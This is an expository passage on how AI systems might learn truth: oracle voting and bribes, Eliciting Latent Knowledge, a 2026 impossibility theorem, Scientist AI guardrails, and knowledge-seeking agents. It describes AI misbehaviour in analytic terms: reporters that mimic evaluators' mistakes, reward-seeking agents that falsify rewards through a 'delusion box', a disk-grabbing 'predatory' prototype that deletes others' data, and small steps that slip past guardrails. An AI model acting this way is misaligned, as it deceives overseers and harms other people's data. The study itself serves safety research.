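A program could also ask people. Blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers keep without a central owner, have needed a way to automate this. A program on a blockchain can hold bets and pay the winners, but it cannot find out who won without an oracle, a service that brings in facts from outside. Some oracles get these facts by a vote.

In a typical design, voters deposit tokens and choose an answer without seeing the other votes. The oracle then rewards those who voted with the majority, often from the deposits of those who did not. It cannot reward accuracy directly because it has no other way to check which answer is correct.

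The designers expect the true answer to win because of an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who have to coordinate without talking look for an answer that stands out, as when two strangers who must meet somewhere in New York both go to Grand Central Station at noon. If the question is who won yesterday's football match, the real winner stands out because every voter can look it up and knows that the others can too. Voters who wanted a false answer to win would have to agree on which one to give.

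Still, the voter considers only how the others will vote. If each voter in the majority gains one token and each voter in the minority loses one, a voter who thinks the majority will say "yes" with probability *m* gains 2*m* − 1 tokens on average by voting "yes". The fact in question affects the vote only as long as voters expect others to follow it.

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a bribe that exploits an oracle's rewards for voting with the majority and can cost the briber nothing. Suppose the oracle pays P to each voter in the majority and nothing to the rest. A briber makes a binding promise to pay slightly more than P to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. A voter who chooses the false answer receives P if it wins and more than P if it loses, which is better than voting for the truth in either case. If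 everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

Even when no one is bribed, votes are a less reliable guide to the truth if the question is ambiguous. A question about the height of Everest has no single answer unless it specifies whether the snow on the summit counts. If it doesn't, voters look for the reading they expect others to choose.

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, settles its bets through an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, and others have two hours to challenge it by posting their own. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote (Fortune, 2024). Bettors put 3.6 billion dollars into Polymarket's market on the 2024 American presidential election. The market resolved by the day after the vote, on the result that every news outlet was reporting.

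A smaller market went wrong in March 2025. Bettors had put about 7 million dollars on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. According to CoinDesk (2025), the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March and the market paid out on "yes", although there was no official agreement. Proposing a result required a bond of 750 dollars. Many users blamed a "whale", a large holder of UMA tokens. ForkLog relayed journalist Colin Wu's claim that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, after the market's deadline.

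If Wu's figure is right, the whale did not have a majority. A holder with a quarter of the votes needs a third of the rest to reach half, so others must also have voted "yes". Some may have thought that a government can "agree" before it signs, and others may have expected "yes" to win. The count would be the same either way. But the case does show how cheap such a verdict can be, since a token holder who has also bet on "yes" will vote for it whenever the bet is worth more than the tokens at risk.

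The archive program could send its disputed statements to such an oracle, but then it would have a reason to vote. Weighting votes by tokens prevents it from gaining votes by running a thousand copies of itself, but it could still buy tokens.

### Treating success as proof

Science seems to offer a better model, since a scientist tests a claim by acting on it. In *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to do the same without human judges. They conclude from Tarski's theorem that a language model can only assign a low probability to even "1 + 1 = 328", not firmly reject it. This overstates the theorem, which shows only that a sufficiently rich language cannot define its own truth, and even a pocket calculator can reject the sum. Their practical argument is stronger, because a model graded against human answers may lose marks for discovering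 something that people don't know.

Alhajir and colleagues replace the human grader with a number that has no upper limit and that the system can influence but "not control or game". In their main example, the system tries to take over as much disk space as possible, and a strategy counts as correct if it gains space and wrong if it does not. They also suggest using the value of a trading account or the number of followers on social media, and write that "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one".

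The team built a prototype from three cooperating agents that run in containers (sealed-off compartments on a computer). One agent explores the storage and the network, the second proposes a strategy, and the third writes the code and tests it in a separate container first. The system records each strategy with its code and the amount of space gained, then uses these records to train the model. The first trials used GPT and Claude. The main version uses Qwen 7B, a small open model that the team could retrain and that rarely refused such tasks. The paper describes the prototype and gives reasons to expect it to work, but it reports no measured results, either for the space gained or for any improvement after retraining.

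Some of those reasons are good. If 10 more gigabytes are free after a script runs, then the script freed 10 gigabytes on that machine, and no vote or eloquent argument could change that. Training on such records might also keep a model from drifting away from reality as it learns from its own output, which Alhajir and colleagues hope to test.

Results are harder to interpret when a belief is more general than the record. People drained marshes for centuries because they thought bad air caused malaria. Draining worked, but only because it removed the places where mosquitoes bred. A success supports a belief only to the extent that it was more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the program gives a claim a probability of 0.5 before the test. If success has probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.01 when it is false, a success raises the claim's probability to about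 0.99. If success has probability 0.9 either way, the claim's probability stays at 0.5.

The three suggested rewards differ greatly in how well they indicate true beliefs. When a script is meant to free disk space, a mistaken idea about the file system usually leads to failure, so success is informative. Trading profits are weaker evidence. If a thousand programs trade at random and each has an even chance of a gain in any month, about one of them will profit ten months in a row. A large following may even be evidence against a claim, because a false rumour can attract more followers than a dull correction. An archive that kept whatever won followers would collect popular statements, whether or not they were true.

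Alhajir and colleagues base their method on the principle that "fitness beats truth", a phrase from research on the evolution of perception. According to that research, creatures that perceive what helps them survive will displace creatures that perceive the world accurately. This is an odd foundation for a method of finding truth, because if it is correct, we should expect selecting systems by their success to produce useful illusions.

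The paper also acknowledges that any trick short of editing the number itself counts as success, including buying followers or hacking the owner's other trading accounts. The disk-space version is allowed to delete data on its own machine or on others it can reach, and its designers describe it as "essentially a predatory operating system" that would be hard to sell. Given this reward, the archive program would erase other people's records and use the space to store what it had learned about erasing them.

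### What each proxy measures

A more capable program is usually better at finding the right answer, but it is also better at influencing the score, vote or result used as a proxy for that answer. These proxies are therefore most reliable with programs too weak to influence them.

| Proxy | What it measures when nobody games it | What it measures when someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score | How well the forecaster's probabilities match recorded outcomes | The forecaster's power over the outcomes or the record |
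| Right-or-wrong grade without a penalty | Knowledge mixed with lucky guesses | Willingness to guess |
| Majority vote with rewards | What voters expect each other to say, which is usually the truth if the fact is public and the question clear | Who can buy enough votes or make a credible bribe |
| Success in the environment | Whether an action had the measured effect in that situation | Skill at raising the number by any available means |

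## Getting true answers that people cannot check

Scores, votes and tests of success all need an outcome that somebody can observe. The archive program would be most valuable where nobody can observe one, for example if it compared thousands of instrument logs and worked out that one was forged. Its designer would want to ask what it had found and get a truthful answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting such an answer. "Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks.

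### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's sensors, locks and other devices, and the owner watches through a camera. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake, producing footage that looks as good as footage of a safe diamond.

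The predictor has to account for the swap somewhere in its calculations to get that footage right. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter, a second component that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard ones.

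At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

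| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake | A diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" | "Still there" |

### Why more labels do not separate them

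Even a million more cases like the first two would not distinguish the two reporters, because both answer every such case correctly. Adding cases like the third would be worse, because the person labelling them would be fooled into getting them wrong, and training would then penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a reporter that answers honestly. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as someone can describe a plausible situation in which it yields a bad reporter.

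One proposal changes who provides the labels. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person, who watches. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. The observer checks three others and concludes that all is well. The operator's label is correct where the observer's would be wrong, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer.

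The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a better observer, one patient enough to check all hundred flaws. It reproduces the operator's labels except where the predictor misses the trick, and the direct translator fails there too, so the two again match the labels equally well. They give different answers later, when the system finds a flaw that depends on physics nobody knows, such as a way to corrupt memory chips under conditions that look harmless.

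AI assistants could teach the operator more science, but a reporter could then imitate the best-informed person that the training budget can produce. If training finds patterns more efficiently than people and their assistants can explain them, the predictor will still use facts that this person doesn't know.

Another approach is to choose between reporters by how they compute their answers. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator, because it needs only something like a dictionary, while a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. That works if the predictor's model of the world is simple, but if it represents the room atom by atom, the dictionary entry for "diamond" could be longer than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues saw more promise in penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but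 they found no version that was certain to succeed.

The Alignment Research Center then invited outside proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a strategy that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answer with an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the temperature in the vault. To rule this out, the developers would need to know which differences matter, which is close to knowing the right answers.

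### The impossibility theorem of 2026

In June 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalized this difficulty as a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Some points in a diagram stand for facts about the environment, one for the system's answer and one for its reward. In the paper's weather example, sunshine affects the readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Arrows run from the readings and the question to the answer. The developers have the same readings but no record of the sunshine, so they cannot check the answer, and the diagram represents this by having no arrow from the sunshine to the reward.

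The paper uses separate diagrams for the environment as it is and the environment as the system believes it to be. Let *Y* be the fact in question, *o* what the system observes, and P_A the probabilities in its own model. A truthful answer is the actual value of *Y*, and an honest one is a value *y* that maximizes P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*).

A football referee can honestly report what he believes and still be wrong, for two reasons. He may lack information, as when he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes. Or he may have a bad model of the world, as when his linesmen never err but he wrongly believes they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

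Honest and truthful answers coincide when a system is sufficiently capable and has enough information. In this theorem, a capable system must choose nearly the best answers both in its training environment and after changes to it, as when a wind gauge jams and the system must infer the wind from the other readings. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already shown that such a system must have a nearly correct causal model. If the observations settle the question, a perfect model would give the true answer a probability of 1. The system's own model gives it at least 1 − *e*, where the error *e* shrinks as the system approaches perfect performance. Once *e* is below one half, the system considers the true answer the most probable, so its honest answer is also truthful.

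The theorem assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, so it does not cover self-fulfilling forecasts. When this assumption holds, developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones. But they can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true, and the paper proves two results about evaluators who make mistakes.

The first problem is that a system can learn to predict its evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 computer programs as correct or faulty and always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 20 of them. A system that gives honest, accurate answers agrees with her on 980 programs, while one that predicts her verdicts agrees on all 1,000. Every fully capable system will therefore learn to predict the verdicts. The paper calls such a system an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human. The engineer's random slips don't have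 this effect, because the system cannot predict them.

In the second result, the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A system that gives the most probable answer and a system that gives the answer the engineer would accept therefore both score perfectly on the same 1,000 programs. Their answers differ when they meet a bug too subtle for her to notice. If the training method may produce any system that performs perfectly in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

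The proof is little more than this comparison. It shows that a method of this kind cannot guarantee an honest system, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. It does not establish how likely the simulator is, or rule out training an honest system. The main assumption is that the method is "indifferent" between the candidates, and the formal definition qualifies this with "for all the developers know". A good theory of which systems training tends to produce could therefore remove the obstacle without any change to the training.

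### Ways out of the theorem

One approach is to build in a preference for honest systems, as the penalties on complexity and computing time were meant to do. Another is to find an evaluator that makes no mistakes in any situation where people will use the system. Lean's kernel comes close for formal proofs, but no one has such an evaluator for judging whether a diamond has been stolen.

Developers could also use methods that examine the inside of the model, which the theorem does not rule out because it covers only training that depends on behaviour. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model and learns to separate true statements from false ones. But it learns from examples that people have labelled. If "true" and "people would call this true" coincide in those examples, the probe may learn to detect either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*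 recommends testing such methods on models with hidden knowledge. If the experimenters planted that knowledge, they could check the method's results against it even though the labels did not contain it.

Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem because they require a recorded outcome, and the vault's developers need honest answers even when no one can record one.

The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. If they do not, a predictor might forecast the footage perfectly but have no internal quantity that corresponds to "the diamond". It is then unclear what an honest answer about the diamond would be, and the paper leaves that question open.

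### Scientist AI

According to the paper, its results also cover systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed this design in 2025. It combined a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to assign probabilities to statements. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to pursue the idea, now describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that assigns them probabilities.

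Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from LawZero, divide agency into three parts: what a system is able to do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They want a highly intelligent system with few abilities to act and no preferences. The estimator would not even have a preference for learning more. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it would spread its probability over both without looking for an experiment to decide between them. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would look for one, and the archive program might too.

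Scientist AI is trained toward truth without being given truth as a goal to pursue in the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the training target as the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating starting probabilities on all the data. The paper calls a predictor honest if it reports these probabilities without regard to the effects of its report. An honest predictor can still be wrong when the data are poor.

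### "Someone said X"

Most text records what people wrote, which may be false. LawZero's first step, contextualisation, rewrites each statement to include its source. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth". Only direct measurements, the actual output of programs, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

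The record that a source said X then supports X as a successful test supports a belief. If the traffic office rarely announces closures by mistake, its announcement is strong evidence that a bridge is closed. If a prankster posts "the bridge is closed" every morning, whether or not it is, his post is no evidence, and neither are a thousand copies of it. An ordinary language model, trained to continue text, would still learn to produce the sentence from every copy. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat, from which their system would learn more about the people who write them than about the Earth.

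The truth of X enters as a hidden variable, in these steps:

1. The training data contain the record "A wrote X".
2. The generator proposes hidden statements that might explain the record, such as "A is usually careful" or "A wanted to sell something". It must always include X itself among them.
3. The estimator gives each hidden statement a probability, and gives the record a probability on the assumption that the hidden statements are true or false.
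4. Training adjusts these probabilities so that they explain the data well and agree with each other.
5. A user can then ask for the probability of X, separately from the probability that somebody would say X.

The last step matches each of the vault's two reporters with its own kind of question. The human simulator answers "Would a person say that the diamond is there?", and the direct translator answers "Is the diamond there?" Bengio and colleagues hope that training on both forms will keep the two reporters separate.

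In theory, this design also avoids the indifference in the impossibility theorem. It requires a training objective that only the Bayesian posterior can satisfy perfectly, including for statements whose truth nobody has observed. Evaluators don't have to grade answers about hidden facts, because the estimator's other probabilities constrain those answers. But this works only if the hidden variable named "the diamond is there" is about the diamond, which is already part of the theorem's assumption of shared variables.

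Moral claims are handled the same way. The data would record that someone said "torture is wrong", and it is true under any view of ethics that the person said this. Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence on moral truth, and they limit their guarantees to statements that are definitely true or false.

### What exists so far

LawZero's two 2026 papers mainly set out the design and the case for it. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July, Bengio and colleagues gave requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm. They plan to train the estimator from scratch, but say that retraining an existing language model on the new data and objective could provide early evidence.

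Meanwhile, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether ordinary language models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training should produce. Suppose a model thinks a news source is careful with probability 0.6. It gives the source's report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The overall probability must then be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

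If a model answers 0.80 when asked directly, that answer contradicts its own judgments. Potash asked seven models such questions in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. The models had to infer the hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful, from records in the question.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models did worse, mainly on claims with several linked parts. A substantial part of the inconsistency in Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained when Potash reworded the questions.

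In every model, less consistent answers tended to be further from the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A user can therefore detect some unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones. But consistent answers can still be wrong. On a logarithmic scale, the average error of GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers was about four times its average inconsistency. A human simulator could also pass a consistency test by reproducing the beliefs of a perfectly consistent but mistaken person.

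### Whether the hidden variable means what people mean

Suppose a flawed study has convinced most doctors that a certain drug works. "The drug works" would explain why they recommend it, and so would "doctors believe that the drug works". The generator has to include the first statement, but that rule doesn't prevent the estimator from learning to use it as if it meant the second.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also have to explain many other records, including translations, contradictions and measurements. A variable that really tracked doctors' opinions would fit the prescriptions but not the survival rates. The estimator would need a more complex explanation to handle the mismatch, and training favours compact ones. They also argue that facts usually cause beliefs, so a model that includes the facts can explain what many different people say.

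This argument is strongest when someone has measured the traces a fact leaves. If a thief swaps the diamond and no instrument registers it, the records are the same whether the hidden variable concerns the diamond or what people believe about it. When the evidence is this weak, Bengio and colleagues want the system to express uncertainty or decline to answer. They present the argument about meaning as a premise to test, for example by asking the system about the same claim in both forms, in paraphrase and in translation.

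They also acknowledge that their design solves the problem of latent knowledge only in part, because an estimator could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both their paper and the impossibility paper.) Their further reply is that the safety of the design doesn't depend on a full solution. They call an estimator dangerous if its use would raise the chance of some specified harm beyond a set limit, even with a filter on its answers, and they prove that

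P(training produces a dangerous estimator) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous estimators among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous estimator would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody can compute either number in practice. The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a chatbot that can cause mass harm only if the estimator misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

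The theorem doesn't assume independence, which a single flaw could easily break. An estimator that had learned to report what people believe about harm would be wrong about every harm that people overlook, without any coordination. We can therefore learn little from the illustration about the most familiar way such a system could fail.

### Whether the answers still change the world

Even an estimator without goals could affect a bank run by forecasting one. The newspaper's AI could have accurately announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, but it would have scored best by announcing that a run was certain.

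Scientist AI is supposed to avoid that incentive because its training never uses the consequences of its answers. Developers may not reward an estimator for what happened after it answered, or choose between versions on that basis. They can ask what the probability of a run would be if the system published a given forecast. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

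*q* = P(run | the system publishes *q*).

For the bank, all three forecasts qualify, so the scaffold has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the forecast with the least predicted harm, which is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, such as by taking the forecast that is least definite about the future. If that means the one closest to even odds, the scaffold would publish 60% and make a run more likely than not. The forecast still influences the bank under either rule, but the designers choose the rule openly.

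Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these "what if you published *q*" questions is still an open problem. Another problem is that the ban on learning from consequences applies only to the developers. If customers kept the estimators whose forecasts came true and dropped the others, they would reintroduce some of the selection that the design forbids.

### Attaching the estimator to an agent

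A program that answers questions and has no goals of its own becomes part of an agent with goals as soon as another program acts on its answers to pursue a goal. For example, the archive program could ask the estimator which statements are probably true and which computers it could most easily copy itself to, and then act on both answers.

LawZero intends some uses of this kind, such as using the estimator as a guardrail on an agent that people don't fully trust. Before each action, the estimator would estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the action, and the scaffold would block the action if the increase exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An action that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 1.5% adds about 0.41 to the log-odds.

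Many small steps can pass such a check. If the threshold were 0.2 and each of 100 actions added 0.1, the guardrail would allow them all. If the increases simply added up, the probability of harm would rise from 1% to more than 99%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit for the whole sequence, but they leave how to enforce it for later work. Their guarantees also do not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, allow only factual questions, and use a second copy of the system to filter out dangerous questions. An operator who wanted an archive that spread by itself could leave these measures out.

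## Measuring knowledge as information gained

Unlike Scientist AI's estimator, Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent looks for experiments that can distinguish between rival theories. It needs a list of the ways the world might work, a probability for each, and a rule for eliminating possibilities, but no labels, votes or proof checker.

### How the agent works

In the version that Ring and Orseau describe, the agent has three ingredients:

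1. A set of possible environments. Each environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent observes.
2. A prior, ρ, which gives each program a probability before the agent has observed anything. In AIXI's prior, a program that is *n* bits long gets the weight 2 to the power of −*n*, so each extra bit of length halves the weight and simple worlds start out more probable.
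3. The history, *h*, which contains every action and observation so far. A program is consistent with *h* if it would have produced exactly these observations in response to these actions.

Write ρ(*h*) for the total prior weight of all the programs that are still consistent with the history. The agent's utility is

*u*(*h*) = −ρ(*h*).

If the weights add up to 1, utility starts at −1 and rises towards 0 as observations contradict more and more programs.

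Suppose an agent faces two buttons and a lamp, and considers four possible wirings with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The left button lights the lamp only under the 0.4 and 0.1 wirings. The right button lights it under all but the 0.1 wiring. If the agent presses left, the lamp lights with probability 0.5, and the wirings consistent with the result have a total weight of 0.5 whether or not it lights. If the agent presses right, the remaining weight is 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.82. Utility is the negative of the remaining weight, so the expected utilities are −0.5 for left and −0.82 for right. The agent therefore presses the left button, whose result it is less able to predict.

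Ring and Orseau's agent counts only the knowledge it will have a fixed number of steps from now, so it will accept a long, uninformative walk to reach a library. The target moves forward with every step, so the agent never reaches a date after which knowledge stops counting.

For an archive program of this kind, knowing the height of Everest would mean having ruled out the environments in which the mountain has some other height. The program would keep no separate list of true statements.

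### The delusion box

A capable agent will eventually be able to tamper with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau represent this with a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent observes only the result. The box initially passes everything on unchanged.

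They compare four agents that differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in each observation | Sets the number to the maximum, 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
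| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and *r* the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since it yields a reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if a world without a box always pays the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

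*P* > *P* × *r* + 1 − *P*, which simplifies to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that earns 0.9 on average needs a probability of about 0.91, because it has less to gain. These are upper limits, so an agent that expects less than perfect rewards in a world without a box will switch at a lower probability.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If faking success takes three observations and actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once it gives the box a probability above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

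The reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and still observe the rest of the world, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which leaves them unable to observe the world.

The box is useless to the knowledge-seeking agent. If the agent makes the box display a picture of a cat, it will see a cat in every world that contains a box, so the picture rules out none of those worlds. To reduce ρ(*h*) further, the agent has to let real observations through. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment" because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. He added, with some hesitation, that this may be the only non-trivial utility function with that property.

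Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their support for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. They present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an optimal version that knows the true environment from the start. Its utility still depends on the original prior, so it keeps collecting observations that would have taught an ignorant agent something. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly in the long run, but they don't prove it. A learning agent would at least have to try the box to find out what it does.

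They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge-seeking agent then has a reason to protect its code, since a damaged agent would choose its experiments badly. But unlike the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, it does not come to pursue survival alone, because an agent that survives without learning gains no utility.

### Why noise looks like knowledge

As Orseau acknowledged in the interview, the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In a world with randomness, it can get stuck observing noise and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau conceded that one could well call this self-delusion.

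If every hypothesis is a deterministic program, the agent can explain static only with programs that contain the exact pattern of dots. Each new random dot rules out programs holding about half of the remaining weight, and new dots keep coming, so static counts as an excellent source of knowledge by the agent's own measure.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this with two changes. The hypotheses can now include chance, such as "this coin is fair", and the utility is the information gain. To compute it, let *w* be the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses. Their entropy, Ent(*w*) = −Σ *w* log₂ *w*, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the agent is certain, 1 if two hypotheses are equally likely, and 2 if four are. The gain from an observation *e* is

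IG(*e*) = Ent(*w* before *e*) − Ent(*w* after *e*).

Two coins illustrate the difference between surprise and information gain. The agent knows that one coin is fair. The other lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Both coins have an even chance of landing heads on the first toss, so either result brings −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of surprise. If the second coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to

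−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

| First toss | Fair coin | Biased coin, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty about the coin before the toss | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty about the coin after the toss | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Every toss of the fair coin yields 1 bit of surprise but no information. The biased coin does yield information, but later tosses soon add little. After one head, a second head would bring 0.37 bits, but a tail would return the agent to complete uncertainty, a loss of 0.53 bits. The expected gain from the second toss is 0.21 bits, and the expected total from all future tosses cannot exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty the agent started with.

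The repair depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. Suppose an agent reads a record of a million tosses of a fair coin. It learns nothing if its only hypothesis is that the tosses are of a fair coin, but it gains a million bits if its hypotheses are all the possible lists of a million results, with equal probabilities. The agent predicts each toss equally well in both cases, so no observation could show which set of hypotheses measures knowledge correctly. Orseau and colleagues prove their results for any countable set of hypotheses, including the set of all computable environments with randomness. They show that their agent does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions, including those it does not take.

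### The agents in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran small versions of these agents. The environment was a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where a dispenser on one tile gave a reward 75% of the time. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and could sense only whether walls were next to it. An empty tile looked the same as the dispenser, so the agent had to step on a tile, often more than once, to find out which it was.

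The experiment compared three agents with different utilities. One was the information-gain agent from 2013. The other two come from Orseau's 2011 work and are rewarded for surprise. If an agent assigned probability ξ(*e*) to what it then observed, the "Square" agent receives −ξ(*e*) and the "Shannon" agent receives −log ξ(*e*). All three agents planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each move.

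In one test, a tile next to the starting point emitted random signals. Both surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch it and explored almost nothing, while the information-gain agent explored the maze normally.

A second test had no special source of noise but used two different sets of hypotheses. Under the narrow one, the agent knew the layout of the maze and lacked only the dispenser's location. Under the broad one, it had to learn about every tile separately. *AIXIjs* gives the average percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs, with the standard deviation:

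| Agent | Narrow hypotheses | Broad hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the broad hypotheses, the information-gain agent is clearly the best explorer. The Shannon agent probably does worst because its utility has no upper limit. An extremely improbable observation would have enormous utility, so the agent keeps returning to empty tiles on the remote chance that one of them is a dispenser.

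The figures for the narrow hypotheses are harder to interpret. Once the information-gain agent has found the dispenser, its hypotheses leave it nothing more to learn, so no action has any value to it and it wanders at random. Some of its 77% is therefore accidental. The surprise-seeking agents stay at the dispenser because its irregular payouts are the only noise left in the maze. As a side effect, they collected more reward than a version of AIXI designed to seek reward, a result that *AIXIjs* could not fully explain.

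The score counts visited tiles, not knowledge gained. An agent that finds the dispenser on its tenth step has, by its own measure, learned everything there is to learn, but it still gets a low score. The designers could raise the score by making the agent uncertain about more things. This means the archive program would never investigate a question missing from its hypotheses, however important the question might be to people.

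The maze also shows how far these programs are from the theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment. Aslanides and colleagues point out that even a 6 by 6 grid with two possible types of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to hold in memory. The broad hypotheses were feasible because the model treated the tiles as independent of each other and *AIXIjs* replaced the true entropy with a substitute that takes less computation.

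### Compression progress and the seed

Schmidhuber's curious agents use a related measure. An observer who discovers a pattern in a file can compress the file better. Schmidhuber rewards the agent for this improvement, which he calls compression progress.

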